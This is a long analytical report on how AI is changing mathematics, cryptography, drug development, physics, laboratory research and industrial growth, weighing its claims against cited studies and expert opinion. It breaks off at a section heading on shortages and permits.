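A computer can also check a finished proof if it is written in a language such as Lean, with every argument broken down into steps basic enough for a program to verify. Writing proofs this way used to take experts a very long time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly that changed. In May 2026 Meta published machine translations of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, but they were full of errors. In early September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem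 into 13 million lines of code. By 9 November they could do it in 30 hours. When the start-up Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

With such a checker, an AI system can generate thousands of arguments and discard the ones that Lean rejects, including the plausible filler that worried Buzzard in July, before a person reads any of them.

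### What Lean cannot check

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people still have to check that it is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean is wrong because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

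An expert would spot that mistake in two lines of code, but other statements are much longer. Axiom Math needed about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Lean itself has also had a "soundness bug", the kind of fault that can make it accept a false proof.

OpenAI's October release could easily mislead readers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Running the code can also be difficult. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor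 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

These are reasons to read the statement before believing the headline, but they give little reason to doubt the famous results, whose statements many experts have read. For instance, the Lean statement of OpenAI's refutation is correct according to Szeider, although it covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper does.

### Understanding, credit and careers

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the reasons help them prove the next one. A checked proof may not give reasons that people can follow. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, and by late November nobody had had time to understand it. Anthropic's page for its 3-SAT algorithm is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

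OpenAI tried to deal with this before announcing its own refutation. It asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check the proof, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refuted. They worked without pay or confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version "completely unreadable", 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, and the team rewrote it before publication. A working group plans a fully readable proof, an online review by the end of the year and an in-person meeting in 2027. Understanding this one result will therefore take many months, although Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

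Hundreds of lesser results will get far less attention. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed the opinion that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts, but also mentioned that someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of one proof and got it. AI may therefore relieve part of the shortage it has caused, although people still have to read the clearer versions, and the number of readers could be shrinking.

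Three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, set out to ask fellow students how AI was affecting them. Their questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers replied. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026) reports the results, several of which Romero (2026) sets out in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*:

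| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Getting a permanent post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Many of those who dislike AI pay for it anyway. DeepTech reports that about 17 per cent of the 268 spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they fear falling behind. Asked how they would feel if AI solved the problem they were working on, 86 respondents said very unhappy and six said very happy.

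Respondents chose whether to take part, and the most worried people may have been the most likely to answer. They also answered during an upsetting few months, and fewer students may leave than say they will. But the survey could also understate departures, because almost everyone answered before the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Romero takes the answers as a sign that the field is dying. Even if it survives, losing these students would matter, because if AI does most of the proving, people trained as they are will still be needed to check statements, explain proofs and choose questions.

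The dispute over Navier–Stokes has a similar effect on careers, because mathematicians earn their reputations through proofs. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on a more elegant account of their work, but they published early after word of it reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

Haste could also damage the shared libraries of definitions that machine-checked proofs depend on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they fear that calls to do all of it as fast as possible will at best waste resources and more probably do lasting harm.

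### Record curves without a theory

The search for unusual elliptic curves has gone differently. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions, and a simple rule lets them combine known solutions into new ones. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

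Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) notes that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Finding more examples can't settle whether ranks have a limit. That takes a general argument, which neither people nor AI have found.

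The Navier–Stokes solution also depended on a human technique, which was close enough to solving the problem for 10,000 agents to finish the solution. It is harder to tell how well AI does without such a technique. The Riemann hypothesis would be the best test, but nobody can say how much of the proof is new until someone understands it.

### When a theorem can weaken encryption

People can be slow to understand a theorem about fluids without much harm, but a theorem in cryptography can help someone read other people's messages, because most internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In late July 2026 Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses. It spent about $100,000 on tokens, according to Willison (2026), and prompted the model to do serious research instead of looking for easy finds.

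On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy with a good description of the grid and extremely hard with only a bad one, so the good description can serve as a private key and the bad one as a public key. Governments are moving to lattice systems because a large quantum computer could break the most common older methods but, as far as anyone knew, not these.

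Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The other describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain problems about structured lattices. Designers give lattices a repeating structure to make keys smaller and calculations faster, but attackers can sometimes exploit that structure. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. If n is 1,000, an exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹, whereas a typical quasi-polynomial expression, n raised to the power log₂ n, is about 10³⁰. A machine that does a billion billion steps a second would still need more than 30,000 years to do 10³⁰ steps.

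Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack breaks neither standard. It applies only to certain lattice problems and needs a quantum computer to run. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December NIST, the agency that publishes the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident.

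In the same week, American officials urged organisations to switch faster because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography they already use and are trying to replace, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record (December 2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed these discoveries are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, which concern the encryption people are moving to. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries are while they remain secret. Secrecy is still reasonable, since publishing a weakness before people have replaced the system would help attackers first.

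Replacing cryptographic methods is slow. NIST asked for designs that could resist quantum computers in 2016 and published ML-KEM and ML-DSA in August 2024. Its draft plan of November 2024 would have allowed some older methods until 2035, nineteen years after the search began. By contrast, the Claude model's 3-SAT algorithm went from discovery to publication in eleven days. The comparison is partly unfair because most searches for a weakness in good encryption fail, however long they last. But nobody can predict when a search will succeed, and an organisation that waits until then to begin a ten-year replacement will have started too late.

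The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for judging whether there is enough time to replace encryption before it is broken. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early. A hospital that needs 20 years of secrecy for its records and nine years to replace its systems is safe only if nobody breaks the old encryption for 29 years.

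AI that finds attacks shortens the time until current encryption can be broken. It could also shorten the time needed to replace that encryption, because coding agents can find old encryption in software and rewrite it. Some systems already combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Replacement will take longer for equipment that cannot accept updates and for systems whose owners must wait for suppliers and customers to change at the same time. Nothing shortens the time that messages already recorded by an eavesdropper must stay secret, and new encryption protects only what people send after they install it.

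## Medicine, biology and physics, where experiments set the pace

A computer can check a proof in hours, but no program can yet determine whether a new drug will help a patient with failing lungs. Somebody has to make the drug, give it to patients and wait. Fields differ in how much of their work depends on such experiments. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, the speed-up in a field depends on how many of its tasks AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and how much the tasks AI can't do hold up the rest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to speed up less than computational biology.

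### One drug, from idea to approval

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick the protein the drug should act on and another to design the molecule.

Finding the drug candidate took 18 months, according to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. Insilico Medicine (2026), which has an interest in the comparison, puts the usual time for this stage at two and a half to four years. The first safety tests in people were complete 30 months after the project began.

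In the next trial, Phase 2a, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. GEN's *Insilico plans pivotal trial for AI-based IPF candidate* describes the main results, which were public by December 2024. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico then skipped the larger Phase 2b trial that often comes next and went straight to Phase 3 in China. Even so, the first Phase 3 patient did not receive a dose until 9 September 2026.

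The Phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients for a year. Its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's September announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* Many people diagnosed with the disease that month will die within that time.

These durations show how much time faster thinking could save. After the candidate was found, the first safety tests took 12 months, the Phase 2a treatment took 3 months, and the wait for Phase 3 took at least 20 months. The rest will take 36 to 48 months. The total is roughly six to seven years, not counting the time to set up Phase 2a and recruit its patients.

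| How the candidate is found | Time to candidate | Time from candidate to approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual methods | 2.5–4 years | 5.9–6.9 years | 8.4–10.9 years |
| Insilico's AI | 1.5 years | 5.9–6.9 years | 7.4–8.4 years |
| Instantly | none | 5.9–6.9 years | 5.9–6.9 years |

Instant discovery would make the whole process at most 1.7 times as fast as the usual methods, and only about 1.2 times as fast as Insilico's, because the remaining stages limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Even these figures overstate what AI could do, since Insilico's programmes typically make and test 60 to 200 molecules before settling on a candidate, and no amount of thinking would make that chemistry instant.

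The wait between Phase 2a and Phase 3 lasted 20 months, longer than the search for the drug. Planning a trial, preparing documents for regulators and signing up hospitals are partly desk work, so AI might shorten them. If AI eliminated both the wait and the discovery stage, a new drug would arrive about twice as fast as with the usual methods. Achieving a century of medical progress in a decade would require a tenfold speedup.

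### What AI can do in theoretical physics

Much of theoretical physics needs no laboratory, and AI now does one part of it about as well as the best specialists. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in different areas. One problem is to find the width of the first disturbances that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality much longer.

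AI agents received each problem without hints and could write programs and search the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of about $2.30. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Both models got 46 without web search, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but consulting the experts showed that the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

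They ran each agent only once on each version of the test and graded only the final answers, which can be right even when the argument is bad. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a test of 75 problems in quantum field theory. The best models also scored above 95 per cent on it, but in some cases the model's written reasoning did not support its correct answer. A physicist who wants to build on such a result still has to check the derivation.

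By October, AI agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late, after physicists have a theory, a question worth asking about it, and a way to turn that question into something they can calculate. In their experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues present these as impressions, not measurements.

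Better judgement would not remove the other obstacle, a shortage of data. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes that particle physicists already have many ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Faster calculations will give them more predictions to test on the same accelerators.

### More ideas than anyone can test

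Scientists in other fields report something similar. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half use AI every day. On average they say it saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. With that time saved, someone who works 45 hours a week could get about 18 per cent more done. That would be a useful gain, but the estimates may be wrong. The software developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

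About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. A backlog grows when people think of ideas faster than they can test them, though some of the growth may consist of weak ideas that nobody would have written down before AI made them so easy to produce. According to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), AI is helping researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

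Scientists' use of chatbots is consistent with this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But they had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most colleagues.

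### How to get more from each experiment

When experiments are slow, researchers can try to get by with fewer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests choosing experiments by how plausible the idea being tested is, how much the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. Suppose a disease has 1,000 possible causes. Testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments, but if each experiment could rule out half of the remaining causes, ten would be enough. Biological causes can rarely be divided so neatly, but even a rough version of this method would save years.

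Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two from his reading and expertise, and the company's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to show that AI chooses better, and many treatments that work on cells fail in patients.

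Better choices could matter most in human trials, where about nine drugs in ten fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if no trial got shorter.

Researchers can also get more out of data they already have. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data. Google DeepMind suggests that agents with secure access to sensitive datasets could do in days an analysis that now takes years of doctoral work. But old data contain only what somebody chose to measure. Amodei, a former biologist, recalls that large protein datasets often don't show which cells the proteins came from, or which part of the cell, and an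 AI cannot recover that information by reasoning alone.

Simulations could replace some experiments. They work best where people can check them often, as in weather forecasting, where forecasters can compare each prediction with the next day's weather. A simulated liver is harder to trust, because the only way to test its predictions of a drug's effects on people is to give people the drug. Some systems are also chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Amodei thinks even an extremely powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

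Companies could also run many trials at once. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's Phase 3 would need 32,000 patients, which is feasible for common diseases but impossible for many rare ones. This would produce more new medicines, but each would take as long as before, and any idea that depended on an earlier trial's result would have to wait for it. If a drug takes six or seven years to get from candidate to approval, a decade is long enough for one generation of drugs and part of a second.

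### Automated laboratories

Robots can run experiments day and night, and AI can choose the next experiment. In an early example from 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new. The robots had mixed and heated powders reliably, but the software had often misidentified the products.

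In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested the mixtures. After about 36,000 reactions in six rounds, the cost of making a test protein had fallen by 40 per cent. Insilico has used an automated laboratory to study the protein that rentosertib blocks, and reports that blocking it reduced signs of ageing in cultured cells.

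Other systems automate the thinking and leave the bench work to people. Robin, built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and Co-Scientist each did in hours what would typically take a research team weeks or months. They sped up the reading of papers, the refining of hypotheses and the interpretation of data. Blekhman adds that AI is widespread but its effects do not appear in the productivity statistics.

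Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories but acknowledges that they remain expensive and suit only some fields. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them. Automated laboratories work well for running many similar small tests, such as trying out mixtures of chemicals. They are much less useful when an experiment needs a living animal or when the cells being studied take weeks to grow.

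### When more researchers do not help

Ginkgo's robots could run thousands of reactions at once, but the six rounds had to happen one after another, because GPT-5 needed the results of each round to plan the next. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, studies the effect of such limits in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026).

In Jones's equation, research can go at any speed if there are enough researchers, though a λ below 1 means that more of them are needed. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

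Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem, work on it at the same time and combine their results. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the amount this technology makes usable. Suppose research effort rises 10,000-fold and λ is 0.75. Under Jones's equation, progress becomes 1,000 times as fast. But if laboratories can use only 100 times as much effort as before, progress becomes about 32 times as fast, and adding more researchers does not speed it up further.

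Better technology can raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research effort grows, the standard predictions of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

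Nobody knows which of these is most likely, because hardly anyone has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suspects a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

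The model was written mainly for AI research, but the limit is easier to see in biology. If a project needs eight animal studies of three months each, and each depends on the one before, it takes two years however many researchers work on it. AI can shorten the project by finding a way to do it in four studies, or by replacing some of the animal studies with faster tests.

### A compressed century or gradual change

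Amodei makes the best-known case that AI could do this on a large scale. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He lists five limits on what they could achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold the AI back a great deal at first, but thinks it would find ways around many of them over time.

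Amodei estimates that such AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, often on small projects, and many could have been made years earlier. Scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

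If these discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. A decade would then bring 55 years' worth, at the low end of Amodei's range. The higher figures require the rest of biology to speed up too, which Amodei expects because most other advances follow from the new tools.

His evidence has weaknesses. CRISPR took so long partly because researchers could not recognise its role in fighting viruses until laboratories had sequenced enough viruses to compare. The same people may also keep making discoveries partly because success brings them money, equipment and good students. Others think he is too cautious, including a reader who commented on *Machines of Loving Grace* and questioned how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these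 bottlenecks. Amodei is very sceptical that a century of biology could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and few work the first time.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit, while a drug with twice the effect generally needs only a quarter as many. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months, and Amodei thinks a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. A decade would then allow ten generations of drugs instead of one and a half.

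This works less well for safety. To be reasonably sure that a serious side effect affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers need to see about 3,000 patients with no cases, however well the drug works. They also have to follow patients for five years to find harm that takes that long to appear. Regulators can accept more of that risk in a drug for a deadly disease than in a pill that healthy people would take to slow ageing.

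The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products that use them and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own pace, and adoption is slowest where mistakes can hurt people. One of the paper's examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers studied it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, just as factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and reorganize work to suit them.

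Events in 2026 so far partly fit both views. AI has proved famous theorems and can work on its own for days, as Amodei's definition requires, but people still choose most of the problems and run most of the laboratories, so his five to ten years have arguably not begun. Scientists took up AI quickly, which counts against the expectation that all adoption will be slow. But they use it mostly at their desks, and rentosertib seems to be moving through human trials much like an ordinary drug. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this for medicine, though someone developing a biological weapon would not have to wait for approval.

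They and Amodei agree that trials are slow today but disagree about whether better ideas could make them much shorter. The drugs now in trials cannot settle that. Insilico chose its candidate no later than 2023, with tools far weaker than today's. If the AI of 2026 designs much better drugs, the first signs will be unusually large benefits in small early trials, years before any of those drugs reaches a pharmacy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* takes the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously, but allows that such AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation would still take time.

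## Robots, factories and energy

An invention changes little until people build it, often in large numbers. A design for a better solar cell has to become millions of panels, and a plan for an automated laboratory has to become a building full of instruments. AI that could only think would eventually run out of useful things to think about. 80,000 Hours imagines a point where everyone already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision, so one more AI chip would earn less than it cost to make.

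Extra machines are of little use today without extra people to run them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this limit to disappear once AI can replace human guidance and robots can replace manual labour. Twice as many robots in twice as many factories could then make about twice as much of everything, including robots and factories. This growth requires no new ideas, so the diminishing returns that might stall AI software matter much less. Tom Davidson and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for industry than for software.

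### From human hands to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People on a building site or an assembly line wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells each of them what to do next, spots wasted effort and coordinates everyone's work. They guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive and better-run organisations would triple output. People who had lost office jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would increase output roughly tenfold with hardly any new machinery.

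This looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses American data on how much different factories produce from the same inputs. A factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average one, and only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management. Extra workers would also need tools and materials.

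In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The whole network of factories would be able to reproduce itself, although no single robot would copy itself. Some factories would make motors, and others would make the machines that make motors. Many early robots would have a human shape because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could have other shapes.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build larger things. Small objects are quicker to make. For example, bacteria reproduce faster than animals. This stage is the most speculative, and the case for very fast growth does not depend on it.

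### How quickly factories could build factories

American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could cut this to about a year by running factories better and around the clock. They call their work a rough research note, and in one appendix they conclude that doubling would take "a few years" instead.

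Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what some 400 industries buy from one another, for example how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Binder applies his method to the American economy of 2017, with robots and computers in place of all the workers and no other new technology. The series then adds one complication after another:

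| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| Also poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Also delays in building and installing equipment | 14 months |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 26 months |

Robots barely affect the result, since they would cost about as much to make as cars and replace workers who are paid far more. Consumption affects it most. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would keep consumption low, but that is a guess about politics, and the tables cannot support it.

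Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in output over a decade. The last column of the next table assumes that energy use grows in proportion to output.

| Doubling time | Output after ten years | Time until energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years (roughly today's pace) | 1.3 times | 400 years |
| 5 years | 4 times | 66 years |
| 1 year | about 1,000 times | 13 years |
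| 1 month | about 10³⁶ times | 13 months |

Ten years of monthly doubling is physically impossible, and nobody defends it. Binder defends a doubling time of about a year, as do Davidson and Hadshar, but only for an economy that has already automated physical work and shifted towards making machinery. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again, if half of all output goes into investment and new capacity takes half a year to come into use. If each later doubling took 20 months, the figure Binder gives for an economy that reinvests half its output, energy production would be about 16 times today's level after ten years. That would still transform the world, but it is far less than the roughly thousandfold increase that doubling every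 year would produce.

Growth could also speed up. In many industries, a product's cost halves after production doubles one to five times, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect doubling times to shrink eventually to weeks or days. They point out that populations of fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and those of rats in about six weeks. However, flies do not need a chip factory to reproduce, as robots would. Binder finds that a doubling time of four to eight months may be possible with existing or past methods. Cheap robot labour would favour steel mills like those of 1947, which needed more workers but less machinery than modern ones.

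Construction time limits this acceleration just as Ord's generation time limits the software loop. In a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, new machines take a fixed time to come into use. Suppose that time is six months and that machines produce their own value in new machines every year. Output then doubles about every 12 months. The doubling time falls to about three months if the machines are ten times as productive, and only to about six weeks if they are a hundred times as productive.

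### Energy and materials

Humanity uses about 0.01 per cent as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times today's energy supply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of all the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. Other energy sources would not allow energy use on Earth to grow far beyond what sunlight could supply, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

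Long before energy runs out, the time needed to build power plants could slow growth. Binder estimates that an electricity industry based on today's solar panels needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, longer than any other sector he lists. An economy that relied on such panels could not double its output faster than about every 17 months. Thin panels designed to last one year instead of 25 would need far less material, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a power system built from them could double in ten days to a month. This estimate is the best support for monthly doubling, but it covers only electricity, and robots and chips have much longer supply chains. It also relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

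Different materials would run short at different times. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Generating about 55 times today's world power supply with his lightweight solar panels would take roughly 12 million tonnes of tin, twice the known reserves, and 884 million tonnes of copper, about 90 per cent of reserves. Reserves usually grow when prices rise, and engineers can often substitute one metal for another, so shortages are unlikely to prevent the first few doublings.

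### What robots can do now

These calculations assume that machines can do all the physical work, which they cannot yet do. In November, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable. Humanoid robots running the company's models worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, moving metal brackets from bins to containers in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) points out that this was a proof of concept and that the companies did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. If the 96 per cent applies to each bracket, a container of 20 brackets would be filled correctly only 44 per cent of the time.

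General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of models operating a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then tries the task in ten new scenes. The rooms, lighting and task details differ, so a model cannot succeed just by repeating what it did in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the models tested.

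量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF tested the same model on real objects by having it operate a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, 30 times each. The model succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for its predecessor two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which AI had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds a similar jump across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 per cent in the previous year. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of software designed for robots. This supports Binder's claim that AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot. Playground, which evaluates robot software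 for developers, adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Factories have used robots for decades, but Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* describes most of them as narrow machines, such as an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An industrial explosion needs robots that can also repair that arm, lay cables and deal with a delivery of the wrong parts. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could do the remaining tasks. This argument is weaker for tasks that people can't learn quickly, such as getting a particular machine running when only a few hundred engineers know how.

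### Shortages, permits and building times

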